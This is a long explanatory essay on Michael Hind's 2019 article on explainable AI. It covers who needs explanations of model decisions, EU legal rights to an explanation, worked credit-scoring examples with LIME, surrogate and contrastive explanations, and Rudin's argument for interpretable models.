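# Michael Hind's "Explaining Explainable AI" and his view of what makes a good explanation

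## What is "Explaining Explainable AI", and what problem does it address?

"Explaining explainable AI" is an article by Michael Hind, a computer scientist at IBM Research, about what explanations artificial intelligence (AI) systems should provide for their outputs. It appeared in April 2019 in *XRDS*, the student magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (volume 25, number 3, pages 16–19). Explainable AI, or XAI, is research that aims to make AI systems understandable to people. Hind asks who needs explanations and why, and compares models that people can understand directly with methods that explain a model after training. He argues that the right explanation depends on who receives it.

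Hind wrote for students, and his only reference is a 2016 essay by Aaron Bornstein in the magazine *Nautilus* on whether AI is permanently inscrutable. *XRDS, Volume 25*, a contents list in the computer science bibliography dblp, places his article in an issue that opens with a column called "Opening the black box". His article is followed directly by those of Tim Miller, who has urged XAI researchers to learn from psychology and philosophy, and Kush Varshney, a colleague of Hind's at IBM. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, a survey by Liao and Varshney (2021), cites Hind's article as one of three works that sort the people who want explanations into groups. Liao and Varshney had both written papers with Hind, so the citation is weak evidence that the article reached readers beyond his own circle.

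Hind's work at IBM focuses on AI governance and transparency. According to IBM's *Michael Hind*, he and his colleagues launched two open-source projects, AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360, and a commercial product, AI FactSheets. AI Fairness 360 is a toolkit for finding and reducing bias in models, and AI Explainability 360 is a collection of explanation methods. FactSheets are structured documents in which the supplier of an AI system records facts about it, much as a manufacturer declares that a product conforms to a standard.

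By April 2019, Hind had already published research on explanation. That January, he and seven IBM colleagues presented a method called Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED) at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Honolulu. The method trains a model to predict an explanation along with each decision. In the paper, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) also set out why explaining AI is difficult, starting with how models acquire their behaviour.

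### How a model becomes opaque to its own builders

Many AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Each example has features, the items of input data, and a label, the answer attached to that data. One data set that Hind and colleagues used, from the credit-scoring company FICO, contains about 10,000 applications for a line of credit secured on a home. The features include the number of accounts the applicant has kept in good order and the share of available credit already in use. The label records whether the borrower fell 90 days or more behind on payments within two years.

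Training a neural network on such data starts with arbitrary internal settings. A program feeds the model the features of some examples, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times over all the training data, and the developers then test the model on examples not used in training. Nobody writes a rule for who should get a loan, so whatever rule the model follows is contained in its final settings.

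In a simple model a person can read that rule. Suppose the model computes a score from two features:

score = w₁ × (accounts in good order) + w₂ × (share of credit in use)

and recommends approval whenever the score passes some threshold. If w₂ is negative, heavy use of credit counts against the applicant, and the size of w₂ shows by how much. This is a directly interpretable model, one simple enough to serve as its own explanation.

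A neural network is built from many sums of this kind. Hind and colleagues trained a very small one to choose moves in tic-tac-toe. It takes 19 inputs, which describe the board and whose turn it is. Each of 200 intermediate units computes its own weighted sum of all 19 inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. In the simplest version, nine outputs, one per square, then each compute a weighted sum of the 200 results. That makes 19 × 200 + 200 × 9 = 5,600 weights. Anyone with the file of weights can recompute any move exactly, but the file contains no explicit rule such as "block the opponent's row", and changing one weight can shift the scores in many board positions at once.

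Neural networks in commercial use can have billions of weights, and Hind and colleagues write that even experts cannot explain how deep ones reach their decisions. They put large random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, in the same class. These models are called opaque because even their builders, who can inspect every number, may still be unable to follow what the models do. Hind and colleagues saw a problem in that people were using these techniques for higher-stakes purposes because they were accurate, just as their workings grew harder to follow, and these are the uses where people most want reasons.

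Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, uses the standard terms for two kinds of explanation. A local explanation concerns a specific prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's overall logic. For example, "Your application failed because you already use 90% of your available credit" is local, while "The model gives more weight to credit use than to income" is global. The global explanation may be true but not help an applicant who was refused for a different reason.

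The terms "global" and "local" fit explanations better than they fit methods. SHAP, for example, is a widely used technique that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The survey *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* lists it as a global method, while Ma classifies it as local. Both classifications are reasonable, since SHAP assigns credit one prediction at a time and an analyst can then average the results over many predictions.

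### Why there is no agreed test of a good explanation

To work out how anyone could tell whether an explanation of either sort is good, Hind and colleagues look at how one person justifies a decision to another. Mathematicians do this with proofs. They agree on the logic beforehand, and anyone with the training can check whether a proof is valid. Outside mathematics there is no such formalism. Even courts ask jurors without legal expertise to decide whether a defendant broke the law, and the jurors rely on intuition and experience to weigh informal arguments from both sides. Hind and colleagues reason that if people have no satisfactory formal definition of a valid explanation from one person to another, it will be hard to define one for explanations from machines.

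The jury is a looser comparison than the proof. Jurors decide whether the prosecution has made its case, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether an explanation is valid, and they follow rules about evidence and the burden of proof. The example supports a more modest point, that societies settle very serious questions by informed judgement, without a formula.

Later writers agree that a definition is missing. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* still finds no formal definition of "explainability" or "interpretability" in AI. Liao and Varshney set aside the philosophical question of what counts as an explanation and include all technical means of making AI understandable to people. Ma takes an equally broad view, which includes facts about the training data and figures for the model's accuracy. Such a broad scope is sensible for a survey, but a bank can't use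 it to judge whether the letter it is about to send to a rejected applicant is good enough.

Hind and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that, outside a logical proof, the validity of an explanation seems to be "subjective to the consumer and circumstances", where the consumer is the person who receives it. Hind takes a similar position in *XRDS*. The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the lack of a definition, because a question can lack an agreed answer even when the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. It needs evidence about what different people can understand and use.

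Their starting point also involves a choice, because it describes explanation in terms of justification. A loan officer might turn an applicant down out of dislike and write "insufficient salary" on the form. The salary may really be too low, and the applicant can check the figure, so the justification holds up, but it isn't why the officer refused the loan. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. An explanation can suit its consumer very well and still be unfaithful.

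### What European law requires

Legislators have acted without a definition of explanation. Hind and colleagues cite new regulations as one source of the demand for explanations, and above all a phrase in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person subject to automated decision-making obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, allowing them only on certain grounds. If the ground is a contract or the person's consent, that person can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

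When Hind wrote, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, and recitals guide interpretation but are not legally binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had argued in 2017 that no such right existed. Hind and colleagues relied instead on Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, who interpreted "meaningful information" as information that its audience can understand and act on.

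The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled the main point on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile telephone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The firm cited trade secrecy and told her little beyond her score and that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. Yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing. A Vienna court saw clear signs that what the firm had told her was wrong, and asked the Court of Justice what information the firm owed her.

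The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result. In XAI terms, that covers both global and local explanations. The right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons. An expert in the Vienna proceedings had wanted the firm to hand over its mathematical formula, among other things. The Court ruled that merely communicating a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

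In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. A firm that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see.

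Much of the ruling supports Hind's view. The Court judges an explanation by whether the affected person can understand and use it, and full technical disclosure can fail that test. The judges cite the same official guidance that Hind and colleagues had quoted six years earlier, which advises firms to find "simple ways" to tell people the rationale for a decision. But the firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a simple account suited to its audience would still fall short if it misdescribed the process. CK had good grounds to suspect that the account she received did so.

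The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, adds a right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one used for credit assessment, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, which is the organisation using the system, such as a bank, must provide it. As agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, the right extends to decisions in which a human took part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated ones.

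Which of these duties apply today depends on the EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute a heavier compliance burden than expected to delays in technical standards and national arrangements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July and reports that it postpones obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. Under the amended *Article 113*, the main requirements for those systems start on 2 December 2027. The Act's general starting date remains 2 August 2026, and the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* do not include Article 86.

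On that reading, the right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but its practical force is less certain. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, so a deployer might argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. The supplier's duty to give deployers the instructions they would need to build an explanation has also been postponed. A bank could therefore have to give its customers reasons that it has no right under the Act to get from its supplier.

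The GDPR right has no such gap. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR too, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, reported in July 2026 that the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative process and that disagreement over its content had delayed a vote due on 29 June. The 2025 ruling remains the more secure legal basis for a person in CK's position.

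## Who needs an explanation, and can one explanation serve everyone?

CK wanted to know why a mobile operator had refused her a contract. An engineer at the credit-scoring firm, looking at the same score, might only want to know whether the model was working. Hind and colleagues start from such differences. Their TED paper describes four groups of explanation consumers, who differ in what they want to learn and in how much detail and specialist language they can handle.

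| Group | Examples | What they want | Complexity they can use | Specialist language they can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | Physicians, loan officers, judges | Confidence in the system's recommendations, and insight that improves later decisions | Limited | A great deal |
| Affected people | Patients, loan applicants, people under arrest | To know whether their treatment was fair and what they could change to get another result | Very little | Very little |
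| Regulators | Government agencies | Assurance that decisions are safe and fair and do not harm society | Perhaps less than system builders | No rating |
| System builders | Data scientists, developers | To know whether the system works as expected and how to improve it | The most | No rating |

These ratings are estimates, several of them cautiously worded. For example, Hind and colleagues suggest that regulators may be satisfied with evidence that the overall process, including the training data, is fair. Regulators may not understand a system's inner workings as well as its builders do.

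Hind's *XRDS* article probably names much the same groups as the TED paper. Liao and Varshney draw on the article and two other works to list five groups: developers, business owners or administrators, decision makers, people whose lives the system could affect, and regulators. The TED paper includes all but the business owners. Because the list combines three works, we can't tell from it exactly which groups Hind's article names.

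Hind and colleagues set three requirements for an explanation. The first is "justification": the explanation must give grounds for the decision that increase trust in it, often including something the consumer can check. The second is "complexity match": the explanation must be no more complex than the consumer can handle. An equation may suit a statistician but not someone without technical training. The third is "domain match": the explanation must use the relevant terms of the field, so an explanation of a diagnosis needs words that the physician or patient reading it will understand. Because people differ in vocabulary and tolerance for detail, no single explanation can suit everyone, and Hind and colleagues conclude that it seems impossible to produce a meaningful one without knowing anything about the consumer.

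Hind's requirement that an explanation match its consumer is easier to defend than his requirement that it increase trust. A good explanation of a bad decision ought to lower trust, because it lets the consumer see what went wrong. People can also trust a system too easily. Liao and Varshney describe a study of a nutrition recommender in which explanations with no useful information produced about as much trust as real ones. Hind also doesn't mention faithfulness in any of his three requirements.

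### One loan decision, three explanations

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a 2019 paper by Arya, Bellamy, Hind, Liao, Varshney and 15 others at IBM Research, applies the idea to an imaginary bank. The bank decides on loans using a complex mixture of statistical models and business rules, which it would like to keep. It therefore needs mostly post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is built.

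A loan officer wants to check a model's recommendation to approve Alice's application. Arya and colleagues would show the officer earlier applicants who resembled Alice and whose applications succeeded. Bob, whose application failed, wants to know why and what he could do about it, so he gets the features of his profile that made the difference. A bank executive cares less about Alice or Bob than about whether the model generally relies on sensible factors. The executive gets a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the complex one so that people can read it.

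If the bank gave Bob the officer's explanation, he would see other people with similar finances whom it had also refused. He might conclude that the bank was consistent, but he wouldn't learn what to change, and he would be looking at other customers' records. The executive, seeing only a handful of people like Alice, would learn little about how the model treats everyone else.

Bob might be told that the model would have approved his loan if he had used less than half of his available credit. A loan officer could learn the model's cutoff from this explanation, but not whether that cutoff is sensible. An executive would learn what mattered for Bob, but other features might matter more for most applicants.

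The executive's surrogate has a different weakness. It matches the original model on most applications, but not necessarily all. Bob's refusal could be one of the exceptions, and he might then spend a year improving the wrong thing. Even if the surrogate gets his case right, he has to work out which rule counted against him. The officer would have a summary of the bank's general policy but no similar customers to compare with Alice.

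The needs do overlap, because an officer who has to phone Bob with the bad news also needs the explanation meant for Bob. The case is hypothetical, so it shows why the premise is plausible but doesn't test it on real officers or applicants.

Arya and colleagues designed the AI Explainability 360 toolkit on the premise that different people need different explanations. The first version contained eight explanation methods and two metrics, one of them for faithfulness. To help people choose a method, they made a short decision tree. It asks whether the consumer wants to understand the data or the model, whether they want to understand one prediction or the model's overall behaviour, and whether similar cases or a list of features would help more. A question mark at the end of a branch means that the toolkit has no method of that kind. In their own comparison with eight other toolkits, only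 theirs offered explanations for particular types of consumer.

Bob would not use the toolkit himself, however. Arya and colleagues say that a data scientist would more often choose for the consumer, although they write as though each consumer followed the decision tree. They also focus on static explanations, which don't change in response to the consumer's questions.

### Are four groups too coarse?

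Liao and Varshney find such groups useful for thinking about different consumers but say they lack "granularity". Their example is a doctor who uses an AI system to assess patients' risks. When she is learning to use it, she wants an overview of how it works. Later, when she sees a patient, she wants the reasoning behind that patient's assessment. She is a decision maker both times, so her group doesn't determine which explanation she needs. People in any group may also want to check a model for bias.

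They propose starting instead with the questions people ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, had already developed a bank of such questions (Sarah Miller, not the Tim Miller who wrote for *XRDS*). They listed the kinds of explanation that existing methods could produce and the questions each kind could answer. They then discussed the list with 20 designers and other user-experience practitioners at IBM, and added questions that users of the practitioners' products had asked.

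The resulting question bank has more than 50 questions in nine categories. Some concern a single prediction: why the model made it, why it didn't make a different one, what would change it, and what could vary without changing it. Others cover what happens if an input changes, how the model works overall, how well it performs, what data it learned from, and what people can do with its output. Under these categories, the executive is asking how the model works, the officer why it recommended Alice, and Bob what would change his result. If Bob instead asks why the lender turned him down but approved his neighbour, he needs a comparison rather than a list of things to improve.

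Starting from questions handles the doctor's case well, since her question changes while her job does not. A defender of Hind could point out that Hind and colleagues call a valid explanation subjective to the consumer "and circumstances", which allows one person to need different explanations at different times. The question bank covers a wide range of questions, but the evidence behind it comes from designers at one company who were mostly speaking for their users. A question also doesn't settle how to word the answer. A doctor and her patient can both ask why the model predicts a high risk, and they will probably need different vocabulary.

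Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that classifying people by role conflates what they know with what they need. A role such as "consumer of the model" covers both doctors and patients, who have very different medical knowledge. An auditor may want to examine individual predictions as closely as a developer does, without having a developer's training.

Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can be formal (from textbooks), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). It can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the wider social setting. A patient who has lived with diabetes for 30 years may have little formal medical knowledge but a great deal of personal knowledge, which a scale from novice to expert would not capture. Needs range from long-term goals, such as trusting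 a model, through objectives, such as contesting a decision, to immediate tasks, such as spotting a mistake. The researchers applied the scheme to 58 papers on interpretable systems or their users and found that it could consistently describe the people involved.

This exposes a flaw in the table of four groups. A retired loan officer who applies for a loan belongs with the affected people, the group Hind and colleagues consider least able to follow industry terms. The requirements of complexity match and domain match still hold, because they concern what the person can understand, whatever their role. The groups are also useful in practice. A bank knows that Bob has applied for a loan but usually doesn't know how much statistics he has studied, so his role allows a reasonable first guess at what he can understand.

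In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) still use four similar groups: developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions. They rate each group's technical knowledge and knowledge of the field, warn against relying on job titles, and note that one person can have several roles. The continued use of such groups suggests that designers find it hard to work without them, but it doesn't prove that they lead to better explanations.

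### Judging an explanation by the decision it improves

An explanation can use the right words at the right level and still not affect what anyone does. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues in her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that explanations are a means to an end. She says researchers who propose a new kind of explanation should name a task that it helps people do better and say how they expect people to use it. The post is based on a paper she wrote with two co-authors.

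In that paper, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat a task as a choice of action whose score depends on something the person doesn't yet know. Their example is a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and not doing one scores 0.5. Let u(a, s) be the score of action a when the true state is s, and let X be the features of the case. An ideal decision maker, who knows how the features relate to the disease, would score on average

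R(X) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | X ] ]

by choosing the best action for each patient. Someone who knew only how common the disease was would have to treat all patients alike, and could score at best

R(∅) = maxₐ E[ u(a, s) ].

The difference, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain from information about individual patients. Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate it at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score from treating everyone alike. An explanation could therefore help on this task. If the difference were close to zero, even a perfect explanation of each case would be nearly useless.

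Guo and colleagues also prove that explanations of the usual kind cannot help an ideal decision maker, because a program computes them from the features and the model's prediction, which the ideal decision maker already has. Real people cannot extract everything from the raw data, and an explanation may help them get more out of it. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend two further measurements: how much of the possible gain people miss when they decide unaided, and how much the explanation improves their decisions in an experiment.

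So far, such improvements have been hard to find. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments on people making decisions with AI, in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions. The 2026 position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, which draws on recent conference papers and a survey of practitioners, finds that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often generate and then discard them.

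Much of Hullman's argument is compatible with Hind's position. To measure how much information people leave unused, we must first decide which people to measure, and a loan officer will leave less unused than an applicant. Each of the four groups also has a purpose, and Hullman's own examples include a rejected applicant deciding whether to work on changing an application, the same decision Bob faces. Her argument is a stronger objection to the requirement that explanations increase trust. If the model is wrong about Alice, an explanation that makes the officer more confident in the model leads to a worse decision.

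Some explanations may be worth having even when they don't raise a score. One reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor advising a student against a physics degree because she would probably regret it. If she learns that the reason is the department's mistreatment of women, she might enrol out of indignation. Her chance of regret goes up, but she has acted on values that the score left out. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision wrongly. A defender of Hind could also cite the legal right to contest a decision, since people may be owed reasons whether or not those reasons help them choose better.

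### Separate explanations or a shared record?

If the bank gives the officer, Bob and the executive separate explanations, somebody has to make sure they agree. The surrogate might show income as the most important factor while Bob's letter mentions only his use of credit. Both could be reasonable summaries, but nobody who saw just one would notice that they seem to conflict.

*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, questions the practice of tailoring a separate explanation to each audience. It begins with a developer and a regulator who study the same chart of influential features and disagree about whether it explains anything. The paper traces the problem to an older philosophical theory that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. A correct deduction may still not answer the question someone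 asked.

The paper proposes "hospitality", in which one record of a case gives several legitimate questions each a labelled answer drawn from the same decision. Where the answers differ, the record shows the difference. The bank would put the credit-use answer and the income answer in one file, each marked with the question it addresses.

A defender of Hind can accept most of this. The record still contains different answers for different questions, and Bob still needs his in words he can follow. The record also lets him check his answer against what the bank has told other people. This improves on the scheme of Arya and colleagues, in which each consumer follows a separate branch to a separate method. But a record with every answer in it is longer and harder to read, and Hind and colleagues expect affected people to cope with complexity less well than any other group.

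### What developers write for patients and nurses

All these proposals depend on someone who can write explanations for other people. In practice, developers have mostly produced explanations for themselves. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed people at organisations using explanation methods. They found that engineers and data scientists were the main users of local explanations, checking models with them before release.

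Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, ran two experiments on what happens when developers have to explain a system to its users. The 194 participants were graduate students on a course about building machine-learning software, and most had worked or interned as data scientists or software engineers. Their assignment took about eight hours and concerned an imaginary low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device grades the disease from 0 to 4 using images of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Nurses or volunteers would operate it in mobile clinics and homes. The students had to write a general explanation of the system and an explanation of a single result.

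In the first experiment, 124 students received a policy on explanations as guidance and assessed their own compliance. The researchers randomly varied the policy's length and stated purpose. Some versions said the purpose was to preserve people's dignity, some said it was to help people work with the AI, and some gave no purpose. In the second experiment, the following semester, 70 students received the long version and lost marks if they didn't comply. The researchers also told them that the general account was for nurses or volunteers and the individual explanation was for patients.

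The wording of the policy made almost no difference. Grading improved compliance with most of the requirements, but only 20% of the second group stated which personal data the system had used. The policy called for language at an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old. Four explanations met that standard, but no student met it in both documents.

Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the solutions would probably confuse anyone without expertise in machine learning. Nearly half of the individual explanations highlighted parts of the eye image without saying what the highlighting meant. One student printed a row of numbers showing how much each pixel along the top edge of the image had contributed. About a fifth of the explanations for patients used medical terms without explaining them. Two-thirds of the solutions ignored how people would use the device, leaving out, for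 example, what a patient should do next. Only this last problem improved significantly when the researchers enforced the policy, but the second group had also been told who their readers were, so grading may not explain all of the improvement.

The students had no access to patients or clinicians and had trained mainly in technical methods, so a company with designers and medical staff might do better. The researchers had interviewed patients and medical professionals beforehand, but they judged the results themselves rather than asking patients or nurses to do so. A few students did write clearly. One told the patient what the scan showed, warned that the condition could lead to blindness and advised seeing a specialist urgently.

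These results support Hind's claim that an explanation suited to a developer can be unsuitable for a patient. They also cast some doubt on the plan behind AI Explainability 360, in which a data scientist chooses on the consumer's behalf, because students who knew they were writing for patients still wrote for people like themselves. Hind's TED method avoids part of this problem by taking its explanations from experts in the field, but even experts would have to limit the detail they include. The explanations that Nahar and colleagues considered suitable for patients still contained far more than the clinicians they had spoken to wanted, such as instructions for reading the highlighted image.

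## Should a model be understandable in itself, or explained afterwards?

A bank that owes Bob an explanation of its loan decision can provide one in two ways. It can make the decision with a directly interpretable model and tell him which part of the model counted against him, or it can use an opaque model and produce a post-hoc explanation with a separate method. Hind compares the two approaches in *XRDS*. Arya, Hind and colleagues call a model directly interpretable if its transparency lets "most consumers" understand it, and give a small decision tree as an example.

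In the decision tree that Hind and his colleagues made for choosing an explanation method, this choice comes fourth, after static or interactive, data or model, and local or global. The tree has branches for directly interpretable models, post-hoc methods, and self-explaining models, which give a reason with each prediction but may still have unreadable inner workings. Choosing between local and global first suits opaque models better than readable ones, because a readable model can provide both.

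### One model, read three ways

IBM researchers built a readable model from the FICO credit data. It predicts that a borrower will repay if the application meets every condition of either of its two rules, which Hind and colleagues print in the TED paper. The last row of this table adds an invented applicant, Carol.

| | Satisfactory accounts | External risk estimate | Revolving-debt burden |
|---|---|---|---|
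| Rule 1 | 23 or more | 70 or more | 63 or less |
| Rule 2 | 22 or fewer | 76 or more | 78 or less |
| Carol | 25 | 74 | 70 |

A higher risk estimate is better, despite the name. The burden is the percentage of Carol's revolving credit, such as her card limits, that she already uses.

Suppose the bank approves everyone the model expects to repay. The two rules together are a global explanation, since they determine the outcome for every possible applicant. For a local explanation, the bank compares Carol with each rule. Rule 2 covers only people with 22 accounts or fewer, and she has more. She meets the first two conditions of rule 1 but fails the third, because her burden is 70 and the maximum is 63. The comparison also shows how she could reverse the decision. If her credit limits total $10,000 and she owes $7,000, paying off $700 would bring her burden down to 63, and the model would then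 predict that she will repay.

Anyone who reads the rules can also find fault with them. An applicant with 22 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 76 and a burden of 70 passes under rule 2. With one more satisfactory account, the same person would fall under rule 1, where a burden of 70 is too high, and the bank would reject them. A loan officer would probably want to know why an extra satisfactory account should lead to a rejection.

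Carol can read the rules, but they can't show her why her risk estimate is 74, because that estimate comes from outside the model. The model's predictions are also only 72% accurate. The rules won FICO's challenge to build an explainable model, but Hind and colleagues don't report how well an opaque model predicted the original repayment records. Without that comparison, a bank can't tell how much accuracy it would give up, if any, by using the rules.

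### If the bank's model is opaque

Suppose instead that the bank uses a large neural network that happens to give the same answers as the two rules. The bank doesn't know this. Its analysts can only submit applications and look at the predictions. But we know the rules, so we can check the explanation Carol would get from each post-hoc method.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from a 2016 paper by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. In a simple version, an analyst makes random changes to Carol's figures to create several thousand imaginary applicants, then runs them all through the network. An applicant with 25 accounts, an estimate of 74 and a burden of 60 gets a good prediction, while one with a burden of 66 gets a bad one. The analyst counts applicants more heavily the more they resemble Carol, and fits a linear model to the network's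 answers by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an imaginary applicant, f(z) is the network's prediction (1 for repayment, 0 for default), g(z) is the linear model's prediction, and π(z) measures how closely z resembles Carol. The coefficients of g are the explanation. From a negative coefficient for burden, Carol would correctly conclude that her debt counted against her.

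Carol couldn't learn from the linear model that the cutoff is 63, because the model has a slope where the network has a sudden jump. The coefficients also depend on how much the analyst's imaginary applicants differ from Carol. If they all have 24 to 26 accounts and burdens between 66 and 74, the network rejects them all, so every coefficient is zero and nothing seems to matter. If the analyst includes many people with 22 accounts or fewer, the linear model averages over two different rules, and it could even look as if good accounts count against Carol in general.

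For a global explanation, the analyst could train a surrogate model by running all 10,000 or so applications through the network, replacing the real repayment records with the network's predictions, and fitting a small set of rules to those predictions. Arya and colleagues suggest a method called Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation, which IBM's researchers also used to produce the two rules above. The same method can produce either a directly interpretable model or a surrogate, depending on which labels it learns from, and the two sets of rules could be identical. Carol's burden is the bank's actual reason for refusing her if the rules are the bank's model, but a surrogate shows only that a simpler model would have refused her too. It doesn't show how the network reached its answer, or any cases in which the two models disagree.

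A contrastive explanation identifies a small change that would reverse the decision. The analyst lowers Carol's burden one point at a time until the prediction changes at 63, the exact cutoff that LIME did not find. The contrastive method in IBM's toolkit also identifies what is already enough to produce the decision. The network would reject Carol with 25 accounts and a burden of 70, whatever her risk estimate was.

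It is hard to decide what counts as a small change. Carol would be approved if her burden fell from 70 to 63, a change of seven units. She would also be approved, under rule 2, if her accounts fell from 25 to 22 and her estimate rose from 74 to 76, a change of only five units. A search that added up the units would therefore recommend that she have three fewer accounts in good order. Even sensible advice covers only one way to get approved.

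### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that lenders and courts should use models that people can understand instead of relying on post-hoc explanations, which are produced after a model makes its decision. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that such explanations are often unreliable and can mislead. The paper appeared in a journal in 2019, the same year as Hind's article.

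Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the original's behaviour. She argues that such a model can't be perfectly faithful, because if it were, the bank could use it instead of the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong for the other 10% of cases, which in the FICO data would be about 1,000 applicants. None of them could tell from their own letter that the explanation was wrong.

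Even close agreement doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation model could then reproduce the scores well but list race as a reason for a defendant's score, though COMPAS had never used it. The defendant might still have a good complaint about the outcome, but would be wrong to object that COMPAS had used race to calculate the score.

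COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of people will have at least one error. The tool also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

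Rudin therefore calls it a myth that a model must be less readable to be more accurate. When data come in meaningful columns, as FICO's do, she finds that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods her team tried on a fixed data set differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results to find and correct errors in the data. Her evidence comes largely from fields she has worked in, and she accepts that some high-stakes uses may need an opaque model, though she hadn't come across such a case.

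The argument that explanations must be wrong works against surrogates, including LIME, which is a surrogate for a small region. It is weaker against contrastive explanations. "With a burden of 63, the model would have approved you" describes very little of the network, but it is either true or false, and the bank can check it by running the application again with that figure. Other sciences also explain things without reproducing them in full. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that four familiar accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else scientists study.

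### The case for explaining afterwards

One reply to Rudin is that complex models often perform better. Sarkar (2022) describes how the better results of larger models have led prominent researchers to conclude that general methods with more computing power eventually perform best. This argument is convincing for images and text. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks researchers can make those models somewhat easier to understand without losing accuracy. The argument is a weak reason to use a neural network on a few columns of credit data without first trying a simpler model.

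Many organisations also have a system already. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* reports that most organisations using explanations had added them to an existing workflow, much as Arya and colleagues imagine their bank doing. Rudin suggests a more self-interested reason for keeping models opaque. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if customers could read the model and do the calculation themselves. Having an opaque system already is a good reason to want post-hoc explanations for the customers it affects today, but it doesn't justify buying another one when the contract runs out.

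An approximate explanation is enough for some purposes. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, say that simplified models help trained professionals learn to predict how a complex system will behave, and especially how it might fail. They compare such a model to a do-it-yourself kit that practitioners can use to answer "what if" questions. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists similar uses, such as debugging a model and tracing unexpected behaviour after release. An engineer who gets a false lead from LIME may lose some time, but can test the lead and drop it.

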